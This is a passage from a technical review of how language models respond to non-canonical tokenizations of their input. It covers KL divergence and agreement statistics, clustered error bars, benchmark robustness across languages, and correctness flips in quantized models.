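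Part of the KL share doesn't come from recovering the word, because the unrelated output closes 8 per cent of the KL gap even though it contains no information about "poor". It may weaken the failed split's own predictions and flatten the distribution, which would raise some very low probabilities. If the unrelated output is used as the starting point, the KL share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, while the other two shares stay at 42 and 46 per cent. The control is therefore worth reporting separately for each measure.

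All these shares come from averages. For a single pair, the top token either matches or doesn't, so closing 42 per cent of the gap doesn't mean the replacement moves every pair 42 per cent of the way.

### Mean, median and upper percentiles

Busigin and Pinter report that the median KL falls about 25-fold from the lowest range of canonicity to the highest. They also give a KL of 0.09 for the top fifth and 1.86 for the bottom fifth, a 21-fold difference, but don't say whether these values are medians or means. The mean can be much larger than the median because KL has no upper limit.

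Suppose that 95 of 100 splits have a KL of 0.05 and the other five have a KL of 9.5, about the value for corpo + r. The mean is 0.52, which is not close to the KL of any split, and the five failures account for 91 per cent of the total. The median is 0.05, which describes the typical split correctly but does not reflect the failures. Readers need the mean, the median and upper percentiles such as the 95th and 99th to tell a few severe failures from a moderate change in every word.

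People who compare quantized models already report KL this way. The blog post *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) lists the mean, median, 95th and 99th percentiles and maximum for six compressed versions of Qwen 3.6 27B. The KL tool in llama.cpp also prints upper percentiles. It used to print the 99th percentile twice instead of the 90th and the 99th, until llama.cpp's *fix KLD percentile output* corrected the error.

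Upper percentiles need a large sample. With 100 splits, the 99th percentile depends on one or two values, so the 90th is a better choice. The maximum comes from a single split and tends to grow with the size of the word list, so it is a poor way to compare studies, though it is still useful for finding examples to inspect.

### Intervals when one word has several splits

Busigin and Pinter give no confidence intervals for the agreement and KL figures, but this hardly matters for the main contrast, between 24 and 78 per cent agreement. If each of the 8,933 words had only one split, each fifth would contain nearly 1,800, and the standard error of each agreement rate would be about one percentage point. Even an error several times larger couldn't explain that difference. Intervals matter more for small differences, such as the one between the two patching experiments, which closed 42 and 40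 per cent of the top-1 gap.

The usual formula for a standard error assumes independent observations, but splits of the same word aren't independent. Every split of "shown" is compared with the same canonical distribution, so if the top two tokens in that distribution have similar probabilities, the top-1 prediction is more likely to change for all of them. Ten thousand splits of 2,500 words therefore contain less information than one split each of ten thousand words.

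Benchmarks with several questions about one passage have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for them. With each word as a cluster, the formula is

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of splits, s_ic the score of split i of word c, and s̄ the mean score. The added sum is positive when splits of the same word tend to lie on the same side of the mean, and close to zero when they are unrelated.

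For example, suppose a study has 1,000 words with four splits each and a top-1 agreement of 50 per cent. The ordinary standard error for 4,000 splits is 0.8 percentage points. If the results for two splits of the same word have a correlation of 0.5, the clustered standard error is √(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 times as large, or about 1.25 points. With a correlation of 1, it is twice the ordinary error, or 1.6 points, the same as for 1,000 independent words. On real benchmarks, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by 10 per cent in one case and tripled it in another.

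The formula works for averages, such as agreement rates and mean KL. For medians, percentiles and rank correlations, a bootstrap is simpler. The program draws words at random with replacement, keeps all the splits of each word it draws, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that resamples whole clusters this way. Pohle and colleagues also provide intervals for rank correlations, but theirs don't suit a list of splits because they assume independent observations or a time series.

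Pairs can be clustered by their last piece as well as by word. Both show + n and media + n end in "n", and if the model handles that piece badly, many words will fail together. An experimenter can repeat the bootstrap with the last piece as the cluster and report the wider of the two intervals. The patching pairs also overlap if one split appears in several of them.

Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. One can test whether cutting off the last letter changes the predictions more than cutting off the first by taking both splits of each word and averaging the differences. If each of the two rates has a standard error of 1 point and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, compared with 1.4 points for two separate word lists. The error is smaller because both splits of a word share a canonical distribution, and its effect partly cancels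 when one score is subtracted from the other.

An average can give equal weight to each split or to each word. Longer words can be split in more places, so they count more in an average over all splits. Averaging within each word first, then averaging across words, gives every word equal weight. A report should state which average it uses.

### Results by group

An overall average may not describe any of the groups it covers. In one experiment on the twelve models, Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole vector at the last position after layer 1 and measured how much of the canonicity gap this closed. The replacement closed 41 per cent of the gap on average, but no model scored between 26 and 50 per cent.

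| How the model encodes word order | Models | Gap closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 6 | 52 to 83% | 65% |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | 51% |
| Learned position vectors | 5 | 2 to 26% | 10% |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi let the attention step use the distance between two tokens directly. Learned position vectors mark each token's place in the text, so the model has to compute the distance first. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why models with learned vectors join the pieces over more layers, but they haven't tested the explanation. The evidence is also limited, because only five of the twelve models use learned vectors, and those five come from only three families.

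For the predictions themselves, they show the rank correlations for each model, but give agreement and KL by canonicity group only for the Llama words, so readers can't tell whether models that join the pieces later also change their predictions more often.

Grouping splits by canonicity is good for validating canonicity, but less useful for finding out which splits are risky, because calculating canonicity already requires running both inputs through most of the network. Four other properties are known before running the model: the position of the cut, the length of the last piece, the frequency of the word, and whether the first piece is a word by itself. The examples "advance", "show" and "media" make the last property an obvious choice for grouping. For top-1 agreement, the margin after the canonical input is another useful grouping, since it separates near-ties from larger changes.

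Language is another reason to report results by group. The title *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* indicates that models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others. An average over English words can't represent every language, and an average over several languages could hide a severe failure in one.

More groups also mean more chances of finding a difference by accident. Comparing every pair among twelve models takes 66 tests, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three would appear significant even if the models were all alike. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, correcting for all 36 comparisons, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few groups before seeing the results,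 and should apply such a correction to any comparisons added later.

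## Whether next-token agreement predicts answers and task scores

The results for split words come from one prediction per input, but users read whole answers. Agreement on the first token is neither necessary nor sufficient for two inputs to lead to the same answer.

A different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Dutta and colleagues distinguish distance metrics, which measure how far a model's behaviour has moved from a reference, from capability metrics such as accuracy. KL divergence, top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap are all distance metrics. They give direct evidence of whether a model behaves the same after both prompts, but evidence from tasks is needed to tell whether it performs equally well.

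### How a difference grows or fades

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated, so one changed token alters the context for every later prediction. If the most likely token changes at 2 per cent of positions, independently of one another, a 100-token answer produced by greedy decoding has a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of staying word for word the same. Many of those changes may be harmless, because an answer can use a synonym and still reach the same conclusion.

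The difference can also fade as the model writes. After a sentence or two, both runs may have the same recent text in ordinary tokens, and the next word may depend mostly on that text, even though the odd segmentation is still in the context.

KL divergence can describe both cases. Let P and Q be the distributions over whole continuations of a fixed length after the canonical and the split input. Then

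KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)],

where pₜ and qₜ are the two next-token distributions at step t, given the same continuation so far, and E is the average over continuations sampled from P. The divergence between whole answers is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each step.

The first-token KL for sh + own is 0.06 nats. If the average KL halves with each further token, the total never exceeds 0.12 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any property of the answer, such as being correct, then differs by at most about 24 percentage points between the two inputs. If the KL instead stays at 0.06 for 50 tokens, the total is 3 nats and the inequality gives no useful limit. Distinguishing between these cases requires measurements at later positions.

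### Scoring later positions and comparing answers

Nikolić and colleagues use teacher forcing, which gives both models the same saved text, to compare predictions only where the next token belongs to the answer. The same method works for one model and two inputs:

1. Run the model on the canonical prompt and save its answer as token numbers.
2. Append those tokens to both the canonical and the split prompt.
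3. Compute the three measures at each answer token, counting positions from the start of the answer.
4. Average over many prompts and plot the result against position.

A falling curve means the direct effect of the segmentation fades. But the fixed answer gives both runs the same text, so the method misses how the difference grows once the runs choose different tokens. To estimate the KL between whole answers, the experimenter should sample continuations from P, because the formula averages over P and a single greedy answer may be untypical. Repeating the test on answers sampled after the split prompt, and averaging over q, would show whether that prompt leads the model to write text it would hardly ever write after the canonical one.

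The experimenter can then let the model answer freely and mark the results. If the answers are sampled, this comparison needs its own noise floor. For example, if the model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, two independent answers to the identical prompt will differ in correctness 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a similar rate between the canonical and split prompts would not be evidence of an effect. Comparing the share of correct answers after each prompt is better, although with 100 answers to each, the standard error of the difference for this question is still about 6.5 percentage points.

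### Benchmark scores after retokenization

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They encoded each question with the canonical segmentation, with a random segmentation at least as fine, and as single characters. They divided each benchmark score by the canonical score and averaged the ratios. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its canonical score with random segmentation and 90.8 per cent with single characters.

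*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends the test to 27 languages and six tasks, and averages the results for random segmentation over five samples. The table shows the share of its canonical score that each model kept in the two studies.

| Model | Test | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20 benchmarks, English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
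| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 benchmarks, English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20 benchmarks, English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 tasks, 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 tasks, 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 tasks, 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both tests, lost about twice as much in the multilingual one under random segmentation. The tasks and sampling methods also differed, so language may not account for the whole gap. Within the multilingual test, though, English was among the more stable languages, while several models had large losses in Basque. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

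When the researchers used only alternative encodings within 5 per cent of the canonical length, most of the loss remained, which suggests that longer input isn't the main cause and that the position of the token boundaries matters in itself.

These percentages can overstate robustness because guessing also earns points. OLMo-2-7B fell from 85.4 to 48.4 per cent on ARC-Easy, whose school science questions mostly have four options. It kept 57 per cent of its score, but only 39 per cent of its lead over random guessing. On Winogrande, which has two options, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 46.0 per cent even with the canonical encoding. That is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so keeping 90 per cent of that score is not evidence of robustness.

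A similar score also does not show that the model gave the same answers. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 71.7 to 68.0 per cent on MMLU. At least 3.7 per cent of its answers must have changed between right and wrong, and as many as 60.3 per cent could have, if new correct answers had offset nearly all the new errors. The real number is probably much nearer the lower end. In the multilingual paper's regression on English ARC questions, the odds of a correct answer after random segmentation were about 30 times as high when the model had answered correctly with canonical segmentation, for words cut equally finely. Both studies mainly provide evidence about whether models do nearly as well on retokenized prompts.

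Some unusual encodings improved the answers. Llama-3.1-8B described the purpose of computer code correctly 82.9 per cent of the time when Zheng and colleagues split the prompt into single characters, compared with 68.6 per cent with the canonical encoding. On sums with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the canonical encoding to hurt performance. A distance metric would have counted the improvements as departures from the reference.

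### Do short answers suffer more?

All three models kept more of their performance on tasks with free-form answers than on multiple choice under both of Zheng and colleagues' alternative encodings. With random segmentation, Llama-3.1-8B kept an average of 90.3 per cent on free-form tasks and 85.6 per cent on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the models write canonical tokens even after an unusually segmented prompt. They suggest that these tokens help the model as the answer goes on, which would be a case of fading.

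The multilingual study mostly found the reverse. Under random segmentation, its two short-answer tasks lost more on average than its four multiple-choice tasks in every model, for instance 16 against 9 per cent for Qwen3-8B. With single characters, the same was true of Llama and Qwen, but Gemma lost more on multiple choice. The length of the answers may explain the losses on one short-answer task, which asks for an answer from a passage. The answer is often just a few words, so the model has little clean text to condition on. The other short-answer task consists of maths problems, where an early mistake may make later steps wrong. These explanations are guesses, and the two results leave the fading hypothesis unsettled. Scoring a fixed continuation at each position would test it directly.

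Differences in prediction can grow as a base model writes its answer. Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama a question split into single characters. At best, 32 per cent of the words in the models' answers were among the 10,000 most common in English. One answer began "I aam glade tio hear" and soon started repeating itself. The model had partly understood the question, but it imitated the supposed misspellings, and its own misspelled words then became part of the context.

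Supervised instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and replies, brought most of the improvement. Further experiments suggested that separating the request and reply into different turns was the important part. A new turn cues the model to stop imitating the style of the text before it.

### Different answers to one prompt

Jain and colleagues examined whether retokenization changes a model's answers, which bears more directly on whether the model behaves the same. They sampled k alternative segmentations of each prompt and decoded greedily from each one. Their measure, pass@retok(k), is the share of problems for which at least one of the k answers is correct. If the model responded identically to every segmentation, its k answers to a problem would be the same, and the measure would not rise with k.

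It did rise for the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B on programming problems, maths word problems and maths problems to be solved with a Python program. So the different segmentations led to different answers, some right and some wrong. The correct programs also differed in structure about as much as correct programs from ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

On average, ordinary sampling from the canonical prompt was more successful, especially in programming. But retokenization lowered the failure rate on some problems and solved a few that ordinary sampling did not. With a limited number of attempts, one method can solve a difficult problem by luck, so those few cases are weak evidence that retokenization finds solutions the canonical prompt cannot.

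Jain and colleagues also followed the model through training. Its success on canonical and retokenized programming problems rose together, with the largest jump at supervised instruction tuning. During training, the effect of retokenization on the model's internal states shrank in most layers but grew in the final one, just before the logits. A model can therefore get better at retokenized prompts while its final internal states remain sensitive to how the text was tokenized.

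### Training on varied segmentations

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After training only on canonically segmented text, the model answered 94.0 per cent of canonical questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were segmented randomly. After training on moderately varied segmentations, it scored 94.8 per cent on canonical questions and lost only 0.5 points on randomly segmented ones.

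Changing the examples in the prompt, without any training, helped less. A Llama model with about 8 billion parameters scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-Easy with ten canonically segmented examples. Its score fell to 71.3 per cent when the question was randomly segmented, and rose to 75.2 per cent when the examples were randomly segmented too.

A model can also do well on average under random segmentations and still fail on a particular prompt. For each letter question, Steger and colleagues searched for a segmentation that favoured a wrong answer. These segmentations reduced the canonically trained model's accuracy from 94 to 6.1 per cent. Training on varied segmentations raised the lower figure to as much as 69.6 per cent.

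The multilingual study tried a similar remedy, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on up to 30 encodings of each English ARC question. Average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent for canonical questions and from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent for random segmentations, but the relative loss from retokenization barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on 30 canonical copies of each question raised the loss to 9.4 per cent, so the varied encodings did offset most of the increase that fine-tuning otherwise caused.

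### How this fits with the split words

In Busigin and Pinter's tests, splitting an isolated word often changed the most likely next token. Yet a model can keep most of its benchmark score even when random segmentation splits nearly every word in the prompt.

The choice of models is part of the explanation. Busigin and Pinter's main results come from Llama-2-7B, a base model, and Zheng and colleagues' base models also performed poorly. The high benchmark scores come from instruction-tuned models.

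The two kinds of test also measure predictions at different points in the text. Busigin and Pinter measure the prediction immediately after an isolated word, where the model has no other context. In a benchmark question, the other words help the model interpret a badly split one, and it has the rest of the prompt in which to do so. The answer depends on whether later predictions can still use the word, not on which token the model would have predicted immediately after it.

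Finally, a benchmark discards most of the next-token distribution. After an isolated "median", many next tokens are reasonable, and a change in the top choice from one to another counts as a flip. A multiple-choice question accepts only one letter, so a change in the distribution doesn't affect the score if that letter remains the most likely.

One experiment could test these explanations together on an instruction-tuned model and its base version. It would involve splitting one important word in each question, measuring KL at the end of that word and at the start of the answer, and scoring the answer. If KL is high at the word but low at the start of the answer, the rest of the prompt has offset the effect of the split. If KL is still high at the start of the answer but the score doesn't change, the benchmark is insensitive to the difference.

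### Correctness flips in compressed models

Research on compressed models provides more evidence on how next-token distances relate to task scores. These studies keep the prompt fixed and change the model, so their results apply to comparisons between two prompts only by analogy.

Dutta and colleagues compared models quantized in six ways with their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Two forms of quantization caused such changes in 12 to 30 per cent of answers on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and in 2 to 4 per cent on the easier trivia questions of TriviaQA.

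Accuracy changes little because gains and losses nearly cancel. Wrong answers change more often than correct ones because their margins are narrower. In the 4-bit Llama-2-70B, as noted earlier, 5.0 per cent of correct answers and 13.2 per cent of incorrect ones changed. If the original model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, the 4-bit model would lose 30 correct answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 changed to the right option, it would gain 18 correct answers. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, although 4.8 per cent of all answers would have switched between right and wrong.

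For the compressed models on MMLU, the rank correlation between KL and the rate of correctness flips was 0.98, so KL closely tracked how much their answers had changed.

Dutta and colleagues argue that such changes matter to users even when accuracy holds steady. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 at 16-bit precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 after compression. Scores fell more in the second part, which is consistent with errors building up, though the second questions are also harder. But some compressed copies of the 13-billion-parameter model beat the original by about 0.3 points, which they attribute to noise in the marking. Noise of that size could also explain some of the losses.

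### Distance without direction

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can be used to pick the better of two compressed models. They scored 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, maths, tool use and following instructions, then averaged each version's scores. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL and this average was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, so versions with higher KL from the original generally scored worse.

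The relation disappeared among the versions closest to the original. The correlation was 0.00 for the 17 Qwen versions with a KL of up to 0.064 nats and −0.24 for the 16 Devstral versions with a KL of up to 0.027 nats. Top-1 agreement was no better a predictor, with correlations of −0.04 and 0.25. The results were similar with medians, upper percentiles, longer contexts and KL measured only on answers.

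To explain this, Nikolić and colleagues split the correctness flips into improvements, where only the compressed model is right, and losses, where only the original is. The volume V is the number of flips of both kinds, and the direction f is the share that are improvements. For N questions,

new score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N.

Suppose that the original answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70 per cent.

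| Compressed version | Improvements | Losses | Volume | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.40 | 69% |
| B | 21 | 19 | 40 | 0.525 | 71% |
| C | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.25 | 60% |

B has four times as many flips as A but a higher score. B and C have the same number of flips, but their scores differ by 11 points. A measure that tracks only the number of flips would rank A first and B and C equal.

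Among the versions closest to the original, KL mainly tracked volume (how many answers changed) rather than direction (whether they changed for better or worse). Its correlation with volume was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, while its correlation with direction was −0.14 and −0.41, neither statistically significant. In the full sets, the correlation with direction was −0.70 and −0.86, because heavily damaged models change many answers, mostly for the worse. These results are consistent with the 0.98 correlation that Dutta and colleagues found, since their flip rate measures volume.

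The evidence that KL divergence and score are unrelated is weaker than the 0.00 correlation suggests. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval for Qwen runs from −0.53 to 0.54. Nikolić and colleagues also chose the KL cutoffs so that the correlation below them would not be significant. They again found weak correlations, −0.07 and −0.23, when they included all versions that kept at least 99 per cent of the original's score, but those versions differ little in score, which leaves little for KL divergence to explain.

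Noise in the benchmarks may hide a weak relation between KL and score. The 16 Devstral versions score between 0.690 and 0.711. Two of them, from different publishers, have the same size and the same KL of 0.0027, yet they score 0.711 and 0.697, a gap of two-thirds of the full range. No distance metric could predict such differences. Even if a weak relation exists, someone choosing between two versions has no reason to expect a better score from a slightly lower KL.

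Nikolić and colleagues suggest that how well agreement predicts scores also depends on the task, because a small deviation can compound through a maths solution, while many different programs can solve the same problem. Their results support this only in part. Among the maths and coding tests, the clearest relation near the original was on maths problems presented as images, with the model reasoning before it answered (a correlation of −0.51 for Qwen). On ordinary written maths problems, the correlation was 0.11.

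### Predicting failure on a single prompt

Because an average over a text might miss what happens on a particular question, Nikolić and colleagues measured KL on the answers to individual programming problems for five Qwen versions close to the original. The geometric mean KL was 1.08 to 1.22 times as high on the problems a version failed as on those it solved, which is too small a difference to identify failures.

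They also paired one version with each of five others and, for each pair, looked at the 163 to 190 problems that only one of the two solved. Choosing the version with the lower KL on each problem picked the successful one 42.3 to 49.4 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the version common to all the pairs had an average KL two to eight times as high as its partners', so the rule probably chose the partner on most problems. The result may therefore show mainly that the common version solved more of these problems.

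Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared 8-bit and 6-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 49.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively, but they chose different options on 15.8 per cent of the questions. Rounding accounts for some of this disagreement, since the 8-bit copy itself differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0 per cent.

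They then used the disagreement to predict which of the 8-bit copy's answers were wrong. The best score was the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to options the 8-bit copy had not chosen. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher score 68.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 68.2 per cent for the entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer, which measures how evenly it spread its probability over the options and can be calculated without a second copy.

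With a badly damaged 3-bit copy, answers with a larger Jensen-Shannon divergence were even slightly more likely to be right, because the copy's near-random predictions differed most from confident answers. Distance from a reference is informative about quality only if the model being compared with it is reasonably good.

Changing the prompt worked better than changing the precision. When Khan and T reordered the answer options and reran the 8-bit copy, the corresponding figure was 73.2 per cent. They did not try retokenizing the question, which would give a second reading of exactly the same text.
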